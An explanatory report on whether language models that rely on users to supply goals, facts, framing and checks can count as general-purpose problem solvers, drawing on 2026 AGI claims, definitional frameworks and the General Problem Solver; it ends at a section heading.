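# Whether AI systems that need users to supply context can count as general-purpose problem solvers

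## What a person supplies when asking an AI system to solve a problem

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and commands for other software, in reply to requests in ordinary language. The same model can draft a contract, prove a theorem and repair a website, so many people call such systems general-purpose problem solvers. But the person making the request usually does part of the work by stating the goal, supplying the facts of the case, setting limits on the solution, and often deciding how to frame the problem. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a system that depends on such help should be called general-purpose. Their disagreement bears on the more public debate over whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary, but most describe a machine with abilities as broad as a person's.

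### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with the phrase quoted in the headline of Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves. Earlier in the year he had described himself as "70 to 80% there", R&D World reported. Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang may still be right, but Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to ask what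 he meant.

It is hard to tell what Huang and Brockman mean by AGI. In March Huang had explained it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that his September post no longer mentioned this benchmark. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, says that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This is a little unfair to Brockman, who according to The Next Web was using OpenAI's own phrase, systems generally smarter than humans, though nobody could use that phrase as a test.

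The AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. OpenAI had reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. Nobody had tried Astra directly on other proposed tests, and for the imitation game the Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. A stronger internal model produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI disclosed that same week, and Astra formalised and checked it. Overall, the Society concluded that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

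The tests on the Society's list also differ widely in how much information they give the machine. In the imitation game, a judge asks every question. The coffee test, based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, gives a robot the goal of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, where it must find the cups itself. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which Astra did very well, comes with no instructions. A system could pass tests at one end of this range and fail those at the other, and people who announce AGI without defining it have not said which end they care about.

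Others object to the evidence itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, complains in his introduction to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who make such claims confuse high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so its designers have usually done much of the user's work in advance by choosing the task, gathering the materials and deciding what counts as success. How much that matters depends on how a model gets its information.

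### How a language model gets its information

A model starts with what it learned in training. During training, a program has the model repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports Google vice-president Blaise Agüera y Arcas's point that predicting words well takes more than grammar, so the model has to pick up considerable knowledge of the world. Much of this is common knowledge, meaning what any competent person in a field would know without being told.

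In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so anything specific to the current task has to reach the model through its context window, the limited stretch of text it can take into account at one time. Engineers use the word "context" for everything in that window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines it as the set of tokens (words or pieces of words) available to the model when it generates output. Here, context means information that a system is given or finds for a particular task, beyond what it learned in training. This slightly different sense applies to people as well as programs.

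When an office worker types a question into an AI assistant, the software around the model first assembles a bundle of text, of which the question may be the smallest part. The Decoder, in *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*, lists the rest: standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the tools available to the model, outside data, and the conversation history. The model then writes an answer or a command, such as a search of the worker's mailbox. If it writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An "agent", in current usage, is a model that repeats this loop many times on one job.

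The loop's reach depends on what somebody has connected to it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), recorded before the launch, Brockman called the previous two years a "connector era", when an engineer had to write a special link for each piece of software and a model couldn't use a program that offered no way to attach one. Astra can instead look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard. This lets a model consult many more files, if its user allows it, but doesn't give it access to facts that aren't in any file.

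When a long job fills the context window, the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a summary. Each compaction loses details, such as why an attempted repair failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in Codex, the company's coding tool, where the model keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the old windows for anything the notes missed. Such notes can also carry over between jobs and serve as a memory. Whether this memory amounts to continual learning, which means retaining what one learns in use and building on it from task to task, is disputed. Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores its memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, provided that it adapts to the person using it.

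The software that does all this is called a harness. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as basically a set of tools for completing the task, but it also feeds the model its observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Some harnesses are elaborate. The one in Karten's *Continual Harness* lets a model save memories, write itself reusable routines, hand work to subordinate agents and revise its own instructions. Others do little beyond passing text back and forth. The choice of harness can change the result a great deal. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize found that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness that kept only the notes it chose to carry forward and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Whoever built the harness has therefore helped the model before the user supplies anything.

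### What the user adds

A user may supply the goal, the facts of the case, background knowledge, a framing, a method, and a check on the result. Few requests contain all six.

A goal is most useful when it comes with a specification, a statement of what would count as a solution. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Those two numbers were his specification, and he supplied almost nothing else. Most people who want help with a business would add facts of the case, such as what they sell and what they owe, and background knowledge the model may lack, such as their trade's jargon or a rule that came in last month.

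Framing is harder to see, because people often do it before they start typing. It means turning a situation into a problem by deciding what the goal is, which facts matter and what actions are possible. A shopkeeper who asks for a more soothing apology to send to angry customers has already decided that the problem is the wording of the letters, though it may be the parcels. Mollick left most of the framing to the AI system, which screened 22 ideas and chose a service telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were about to fund. He thought the plan was plausible and well worked out, but he stopped the experiment before the business opened, so nobody knows whether the framing was good.

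A person can supply a method as advice, a worked example or a full plan. R&D World reported Brockman's account of an engineer at OpenAI who could not get earlier models to do difficult low-level systems work. By Brockman's account, the engineer then gave a newer model a design document, and it built, measured and improved the whole thing. The model did the building, but a design document contains much of an engineer's thinking. Such help can also become a hindrance. Brockman told Stratechery that instructions OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written to show earlier models the right way to do things at the company now made Astra perform worse.

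A person also has to check the result. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did the job, but he told Roytburg that he had to spend the time "babysitting it for three hours". Mollick's checking took more judgment. He wanted a fun website based on a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. He wondered whether he had failed to specify what he wanted or had found a weakness in the AI. A weakness seems the better explanation for the first version, since he had explicitly asked for fun. The second is harder to explain, because he had never ruled out a children's game and may not have known that he needed to.

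### Where the missing information is

The seriousness of a gap in a request depends on where the system could get what is missing. The division by source below is original to this report, and later sections rely on it.

- Common knowledge: what any competent person in the field would know unprompted. A system that lacks it has a gap in its training.
- Recorded context: facts about the case that are in writing somewhere the system could look, given access. Here the system needs permission, and then it needs to search well.
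- Private context: facts and wishes that only the user or the user's colleagues hold, and that are written nowhere. A system can guess at these from hints, but to be sure it has to ask.
- Wishes the user has not yet settled. Asking brings no ready answer, because there isn't one. The user has to make up their mind, and may need to see some options first.

Context can move between these categories. When a firm starts keeping transcripts of its meetings, much of the private context from those meetings becomes recorded context. A manager who withdraws the AI system's access to a folder makes its contents unavailable to the system, even though they are still recorded.

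### Two requests compared

Both requests below fit on one line.

| What a user may supply | "Prove that there are infinitely many primes" | "Find out why our refunds are late and fix it" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A valid proof | Faster refunds, or perhaps fewer complaints about them |
| Facts of the case | None | When goods came back, when money went out, who approves what |
| Background knowledge | Arithmetic | How card refunds work, and how this firm handles them |
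| Framing | The definition of a prime settles it | Open: a software fault, a shortage of staff, or a rule that somebody made on purpose |
| Method | Any valid one | Open, though some remedies will be unacceptable |
| Check | Any mathematician, or a proof-checking program | People at the firm, some weeks later |

A request to prove that there are infinitely many primes is complete as it stands. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and Euclid's proof requires no information about the person asking. Multiplying together the primes in any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so any finite list must leave out at least one prime. The person asking might have preferred a version for children or one that a computer could check, but a valid proof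 in either style would answer the request. Theorists call this a well-structured problem because it has a stated goal, a known set of moves and a test for success. An ill-structured problem lacks at least one of these.

A problem can be completely stated and still be hard to solve. A mathematician can state the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed, in one sentence, but it stayed open until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's AI, Claude. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, as El Cronista reported in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

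A competent office manager could soon sort out the refunds, but no person or AI system could do so from that one line. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information on which the right result depends, and the missing information includes every kind in the division above. Suppose the request comes from the owner of a small online shop. Any bookkeeper knows that a card refund passes through a payment company and the customer's bank, and may take days to show up after the shop has sent it. This is common knowledge, and a current model will have it from training. The dates on which parcels came back and payments went out are recorded context. With access to the order system, a model could compare those dates and find, for example, that the shop sends refunds under £200 within two days but takes eleven days to send larger ones.

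The records may well not explain why. Suppose that after a run of fraudulent returns, the finance manager began checking every large refund by hand and mentioned it to two colleagues in the corridor. That is private context, but a good investigator would see the sharp break at exactly £200, suspect that somebody had set a rule, and ask about it. Even a full explanation leaves the second half of the request, which is to fix the problem. If the manager stops checking, refunds will go out sooner and some of the fraud will return, so the owner has to decide how much fraud to accept in order to save nine days. The owner may well never have considered this, in which case the system can't find the answer by searching or asking, because there isn't one.

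### Four views

The disagreement about such cases involves two properties that are easy to confuse. Generality is the range of different problems a system can handle, while autonomy is how much it does without anyone prompting or directing it. Four views differ on how much autonomy a system needs to be general.

Some, including Agüera y Arcas, hold that a system is general if it can handle any kind of problem a person gives it, whatever help it needs to get started. Others hold that framing a problem is most of the work of solving it, so a system that needs a problem framed for it leaves most of the work to the user. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) presents games in which an agent has to explore and infer the goal for itself, an approach close to the view that a general system must be able to learn what nobody has told it. Still others hold that generality is always relative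 to a set of problems and helpers. That idea is behind the questions Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), where she asked what Astra was supposed to be smarter at, and with which tools and memory.

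## The view that generality means handling any problem once it is put

Seven months before Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced AGI, four academics at the University of California San Diego did the same in the journal Nature. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes, while admitting that language models sit idle until somebody gives them a task. The four (a philosopher, a linguist and two professors of data science) don't think the waiting matters, because they consider a system general if it can handle almost any kind of problem once someone gives it one.

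### Breadth, depth and the Oracle of Delphi

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They take this to require sufficient breadth and depth, in a passage that Salvaggio (2026) quotes and attacks in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth means ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains, so a system that can chat about chemistry but can't solve a chemistry problem doesn't qualify. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they decline to draw an exact line, since any line would be arbitrary, and instead rely on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, however good they are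 at sums.

Their evidence falls into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in the university's account of the article. The lowest tier requires passing the Turing test, basic literacy and adequate conversation. Other researchers at San Diego found in March 2025 that judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The expert tier requires gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. The four judged in February that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and they can now cite the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis as evidence for the third.

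*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives this case some support by arguing that a system may fail at a seemingly obvious task and still have outstanding general intelligence. But it also cautions that excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, don't establish broad ability beyond it. Olympiads and PhD-level problem sets cover many subjects, but in all of them someone else has written the question and made sure it has an answer. Results on them are good evidence that models can solve problems other people have posed. To conclude from this that models have general intelligence, Chen and colleagues need a reason to think that general intelligence doesn't include posing the problem.

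They concede that models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user triggers a task. But they argue that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, would still count as intelligent. They think people conflate intelligence with autonomy because humans happen to have both, and they say autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not required for intelligence.

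The comparison with the Oracle at Delphi may show that a system can be intelligent while it waits for a question, but a system that also waits for information needs a different defence. Visitors to Delphi had to bring a question, but not the facts needed to answer it. In Herodotus's story, King Croesus tests the Oracle by having messengers ask what he is doing that day in Sardis, and the priestess correctly replies that he is boiling a tortoise with a lamb. A language model would have needed information about what Croesus was doing to give that answer.

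A good defence of this view is that lacking a fact is different from lacking an ability. However intelligent people are, they can't work out from general principles that the finance manager of a particular shop has started checking every refund over £200. They have to find out or be told. A model's ignorance of this fact is therefore not evidence of how wide a range of problems it can solve, just as a doctor's ignorance of a stranger's allergies is not evidence of how much medicine she knows.

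This works well for private context. It works much less well for framing, because deciding what the problem is takes ability as well as facts. Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, thinks this step takes most of the ability needed to solve a problem. Framing is also hard to exclude under Chen and colleagues' own definition. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and working out what has gone wrong in a shop is one of those tasks. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, makes a similar complaint about the body. He objects that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of bias towards humans for mentioning a human ability that models lack.

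### Whether a general intelligence must form its own goals

Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous and a self-described novice, argues well against the Oracle. He finds it plausible that any generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in response to novel situations, and pursue those goals adaptively. If so, he says, language models are not generally intelligent and in principle never could be. He would not accept the Oracle passage from a student without more argument. He also objects to a nearby passage, where Chen and colleagues say people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. Perhaps so, but Chen and colleagues set out to establish *general* intelligence, which may require more.

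He is right that the article asserts the point more than it argues for it, but his condition could refer either to goals formed within a task or to ultimate aims. Systems do form goals within a task. When Claude planned a business for Ethan Mollick, it chose to target equipment salespeople who want early news of park projects, though nobody told it to. It did not decide that Mollick ought to have a business. If Conner means goals formed within a task, current systems go some way towards meeting his condition. If he means ultimate aims, plenty of capable people fail it at work, because they spend their careers pursuing aims that somebody else chose.

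Initiative is also easy to add. A few lines of ordinary software can start a model every morning with a standing instruction to check a company's accounts for problems. It would be odd if adding a scheduler could make a system generally intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, treats the ability to form objectives as one measure of how far a system is an *agent*. Initiative alone seems to belong there rather than in a definition of generality.

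Part of Conner's objection still stands, though. The alarm clock gets the model to look at the accounts, but the model must then notice that something in them calls for a new goal. This takes skill, and some systems may be much better at it than others. A system that could never do it would handle a narrower range of problems than one that could, because it would miss every problem that nobody had yet recognised.

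### What a briefing costs under different definitions

Researchers who have tried to define AGI precisely mostly agree with the San Diego group that a system can wait for instructions and still qualify. They disagree about what else it can need from the user without counting as less general.

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind present the framework widely known as "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A "Competent AGI", for example, would do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Autonomy has its own scale and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) confirms in its comparison of such frameworks, is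 not a condition of the other two ratings. One reason to rate autonomy separately is that an owner can always restrict a system. Someone who built an AGI might let people use it only as a tool, for safety, without making it any less general.

On this view, a system can therefore need a briefing from the user and still count as general, but it must recognize when information is missing. Morris and colleagues describe the ability to learn new tasks, and the ability to know when to ask a human for clarification or help, as "key prerequisites" for generality. Given the shop owner's one-line request about late refunds, a general system should ask for missing details, such as who approves large refunds, rather than invent a plausible explanation.

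They also discuss a kind of dependence that counts against the machine. They rated DALL-E 2, an image generator, as an "Expert" system within its narrow field, but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice, because most users could not write prompts that produced its best pictures. Skilled prompt writers sold prompts in online marketplaces. Most users lacked knowledge of how to write prompts for the system, and no amount of information about their own wishes would have made up for that.

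*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song, Gary Marcus and colleagues (2025), defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten areas of ability, including reasoning, working memory and vision, which it takes from the psychology of human intelligence tests. Each area counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%. GPT-5, the 2025 model, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

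In most of these areas, the tester supplies everything the system needs. One reading question, for example, comes with a document and asks how long a battery's warranty lasts, so the system isn't expected to know the answer beforehand. The memory questions require the system to remember earlier context. One asks it to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week, and another tests whether it applies a user's preferences without a reminder. A system that needs the same briefing every day can therefore lose up to ten points, however well it works once briefed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be seriously impaired by it.

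They are also suspicious of workarounds. They call feeding a model an entire codebase through its context window, or having it search a store of documents, a "capability contortion" that hides the lack of a real memory. Brockman, who doesn't mind whether memories sit in the weights or on a scratchpad, would presumably disagree. He is right, at least about the definition, because a system whose notes let it format the balance sheet correctly on Friday has solved the problem it was given. The stronger objection is that such methods break down when a job needs days or weeks of accumulated context, and experiments can test this.

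Inferring an unstated rule is worth only one point in a hundred on this scale. The point is awarded for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number, hears only "right" or "wrong", and has to infer the rule from that. GPT-5 did not get the point. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, would weight the test very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a matter of choice, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the "Levels" framework, says that existing efforts still fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition.

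Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, separate generality most clearly from autonomy and the complexity of a system's goals. They grade generality in five degrees above zero: a single task, a family of related tasks such as board games, several different domains, most domains of human thought, and all of them. They rate autonomy and goal complexity on separate five-point scales. Their worked examples show how widely a system's ratings on the three scales can differ.

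| System | Generality | Autonomy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The car is the most autonomous of the four systems but is less general than either chatbot. Under this scheme, a system that needs users to spell everything out is marked down for goal complexity rather than generality, because the top grade of goal complexity includes the ability to interpret underspecified objectives. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are not entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere they write that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives across domains, which would make Conner's condition part of generality again.

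European law sets a more lenient standard than any of these researchers. *Artificial general-purpose intelligence* explains that the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. That test does not depend on who supplies the context. The Act also regulates models separately from the systems that companies build on them, which assumes that someone else will fit the model to a particular use. The essay compares this to economists calling electricity a general-purpose technology because people can apply it almost everywhere. By that standard, current models are plainly general-purpose. But a general-purpose problem solver has to solve problems itself, as well as being useful to people who solve them, and electricity does not.

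OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by Morris and colleagues, defines AGI much more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model that needed constant direction would not meet this definition, however broad its abilities. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* article, points out that Chen and colleagues shift from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. The difference matters because they could be right about general intelligence without having shown that anyone has built what OpenAI's charter describes.

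### The hired consultant

Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 5, is "AI as a Consultant", a system that plays a substantive part in the work but only when a human calls on it. The comparison with a human consultant supports the view. A firm that hires a consultant tells her what is wrong, gives her the accounts and explains what she must not change. Nobody concludes from this that she can handle only a narrow range of problems, or that the firm has done her job for her. If she needs a briefing and is still a general problem solver, it seems unfair to deny that an AI system is one because it also needs a briefing.

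How fair the comparison is depends on what the consultant does next. Suppose the shop with the late refunds hires one. On Monday she knows nothing about the shop, and the owner briefs her in a single sentence. The owner doesn't have to guess what else she will need to know, because she asks. She spots the jump at £200 in the payment records, finds whoever caused it, and by Friday may be asking the owner how much fraud to accept.

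The comparison with a consultant fully defends a system that can do the same, but not one that needs the owner to pick out the right records, point to the jump at £200 and explain the choice about fraud. A consultant who needed that much help would be dismissed within a week. A capable consultant would also need far less briefing for a second job at the same shop, and there the amnesia that worries Hendrycks and colleagues would begin to put a system at a disadvantage.

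Comparing a chatbot with a human consultant is meaningful only if both have equal access to information. A consultant will also do badly if the owner locks the filing cabinet and refuses to take her calls, and people often give a chatbot even less to work with. It is also easy to idealise the consultant, and we need evidence of how well human newcomers really manage. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks such comparisons are too kind to the machines in another way. A person with a model's memory, data and energy supply ought to do at least as well as the model, so being impressed by the model is like firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing the achievement of flight. That may be a fair point about efficiency, but it has little to do with the range of problems a system can handle. As Chen and colleagues say of learning, a chess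 master who took ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who took a year.

### The universal machine

The theory of computation supplies a purer example of something that is general and yet wholly dependent on instructions. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a fixed table of rules. One table makes a machine that adds, another makes a machine that sorts. In 1936 Turing proved that a single machine, U, can imitate all the others. Someone writes on its tape a coded description of any machine M, followed by M's input x, and U produces whatever M would have produced:

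U(code of M, x) = M(x), for every machine M and every input x.

An ordinary computer is a universal Turing machine with limited memory. It does nothing useful without a program, yet mathematicians still call it universal. A defender of language models can reasonably ask why needing a prompt should count against a model when needing a program doesn't count against a computer.

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who also commented on Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have extended the idea of universality from computation to intelligence. A universal machine generally runs more slowly than the machine it imitates, and one might well think that the code contains the intelligence. When a laptop plays brilliant chess, the skill comes mostly from the chess program. If a prompt is a program in this sense, the user has written the part that contains the intelligence. Salvaggio comes close to this view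 when he describes the human as the first and last node in the network. He thinks that people who use a language model are engaging with "an alienated abstraction of their own thoughts".

The best reply is that a prompt can leave out the steps a program must specify. A program has to determine every step, and U only carries them out, whereas a request to prove that there are infinitely many primes determines none. Similarly, the one-sentence statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not help anyone find a proof for more than 160 years. Alpöge was working with Claude when the proof came, so a full account would have to include whatever he added, but very little of the proof can have been in that sentence.

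So the analogy is a poor one for either side, because it sets the bar for generality so low that every laptop meets it, and it greatly overstates the user's share of the work. It does offer a useful test for particular cases, which is how much of the solution a competent person could have read off from what the user supplied. That person could read off all of it from a computer program, probably a good deal of it from the design document that an OpenAI engineer gave to a model, and almost none of it from Mollick's two numbers.

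Easwaran points to a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as the best case for a genuinely universal *intelligence*. They imagine putting an agent into every environment that a computer could simulate, and adding up the rewards it collects:

score of agent π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simple environments count for more. The agent gets no program or instructions and has to discover how each environment works. No real agent could get the top score, because the ideal agent Hutter described is impossible to compute, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note. Even under this definition of general intelligence, which is one of the most ambitious, the reward comes from outside the agent, so somebody else decides what counts as success.

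### Whether output alone can show intelligence

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, rejects the first step of the argument. He writes on Daily Nous that a big enough look-up table could, in principle, handle any task a person could set it through a keyboard. The table would list every possible conversation with a good reply to each. It would pass every test, but nobody would call it at all intelligent, though the people who compiled it would have to be. The table also exactly fits the description of the Oracle, a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

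Nobody could build such a table. Even one that covered only single 100-character messages, typed on a keyboard with 30 keys, would need more than 10^147 entries, and the visible universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this but considers it irrelevant, because he is arguing about what intelligence *is*. He seems to be right, so good output can't be the definition of intelligence.

But output may still be evidence, and the size of the table matters a great deal to how strong that evidence is. If a system answers thousands of new questions well and can't possibly have stored the answers, it must be doing something other than looking them up. Maudlin replies that the evidence should include how the system came about, just as someone who judges fruit by a quick glance in a shop should become more careful on learning that skilled people have been making imitations. That is sound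 advice, but it justifies only a closer inspection of the fruit, not a settled belief that all of it is fake.

Vannacci (2026) takes the same thought further in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*. He argues that people attribute intelligence to one another because they have no other explanation for what humans do. In his view, the statistical optimisation of word prediction is enough to explain how language models behave. To establish AGI, he says, someone would have to find behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

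This standard is too demanding. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. "Word prediction" describes how engineers trained the model, but it doesn't specify what the trained model does when it finds a proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors in San Diego, admits to Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

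Most of this dispute can be set aside when asking the narrower question of whether models are general-purpose problem *solvers*. Morris and colleagues recommend defining AGI by capabilities rather than the processes behind them, and this advice suits problem solving even better than intelligence. If Maudlin's impossible table existed, it would solve an enormous range of problems without being intelligent. Salvaggio, who denies that models think, grants that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. His case is stronger where no such check exists. A reader has to judge whether a letter consoles a lonely person or a report on police brutality does justice to its subject, and in such work the person who makes the request must also supply the test.

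## The view that whoever frames the problem does most of the solving

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), an early problem-solving program, in 1957. Newell and Simon (1958) described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. GPS kept its method of solving problems separate from the facts of any one problem, so it could use the same method on logic exercises and puzzles. But people had to supply several things, including a test for success and the facts of each new problem, written in a form the program could use. Critics have long argued that whoever writes out the facts does most of the solving, and Herbert Roitblat now makes much the same argument about language models.

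### How the General Problem Solver worked

GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared a problem's current state with the goal, picked a difference, and looked in a table for an operator (a permitted action) that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator worked in the current state, GPS applied it and compared again. If not, GPS set a smaller goal of reaching a state where the operator would work. The program was therefore always doing one of three things, which *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* lists as transforming one object into another, reducing a difference between two objects, and applying an operator to an object.

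A river-crossing puzzle shows the method at work. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross from the left bank to the right in a boat that holds two. If cannibals outnumber missionaries on either bank, they eat them, though a bank with no missionaries on it is safe. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists five things that GPS required before it could start. For this puzzle they might be:

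- A description of the goal: everybody is on the right bank.
- Terms for describing any state: the number of missionaries on the left, the number of cannibals on the left, and the side the boat is on.
- Operators, with their conditions: the boat can take one missionary, two missionaries, one cannibal, two cannibals or one of each, provided that they are on the same side as the boat and nobody gets eaten.
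- Differences to look for: missionaries still on the left, cannibals still on the left, the boat on the wrong side.
- A table connecting each difference with the operators that reduce it.

GPS starts with people on the left bank, and the table's entry for this is to ferry two of them across. If it sends two cannibals, the boat ends up on the right bank, and GPS can't ferry the people still on the left. It then takes on the smaller goal of getting the boat back, and finds that one cannibal can row it. The whole puzzle can be solved in eleven crossings.

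| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cannibals go over | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals |
| 2 | 1 cannibal comes back | 3 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 cannibal |
| 3 | 2 cannibals go over | 3 missionaries | 3 cannibals |
| 4 | 1 cannibal comes back | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal | 2 cannibals |
| 5 | 2 missionaries go over | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals |
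| 6 | 1 of each comes back | 2 missionaries, 2 cannibals | 1 missionary, 1 cannibal |
| 7 | 2 missionaries go over | 2 cannibals | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal |
| 8 | 1 cannibal comes back | 3 cannibals | 3 missionaries |
| 9 | 2 cannibals go over | 1 cannibal | 3 missionaries, 2 cannibals |
| 10 | 1 cannibal comes back | 2 cannibals | 3 missionaries, 1 cannibal |
| 11 | 2 cannibals go over | nobody | everybody |

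The sixth crossing is the hard one because it brings two people back, which looks like a step in the wrong direction. Every other boatload either breaks the rule or undoes the fifth crossing, so a solver that requires every round trip to get more people across gets stuck there.

So there is some real problem solving here, but not much. The three terms that describe a state allow only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, of which 20 obey the rule, and anyone with a sheet of paper could list them all in a few minutes. Whoever reduced the story to those terms had already decided that the weather and the width of the river don't matter, and that nobody may go and look for a bridge. (Whether a program could make such decisions itself is a dispute that grew out of what AI researchers call the frame problem.)

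In a 1969 book, George Ernst and Newell described a version of GPS that worked on eleven kinds of problem, including this one and some symbolic integration. Covering so many with one method was an achievement, but a person had to prepare each of them for the program. Many AI researchers later accepted this division of labour openly. As Geffner (2014) recounts, in the 1980s they turned from writing programs for ill-defined problems to writing "solvers", which take a compact description of a problem in a fixed mathematical form and compute the answer. He calls solvers general because each one has to handle every problem written in its form, but a person still has to put the problem into that form.

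### Simon's doubts about the distinction

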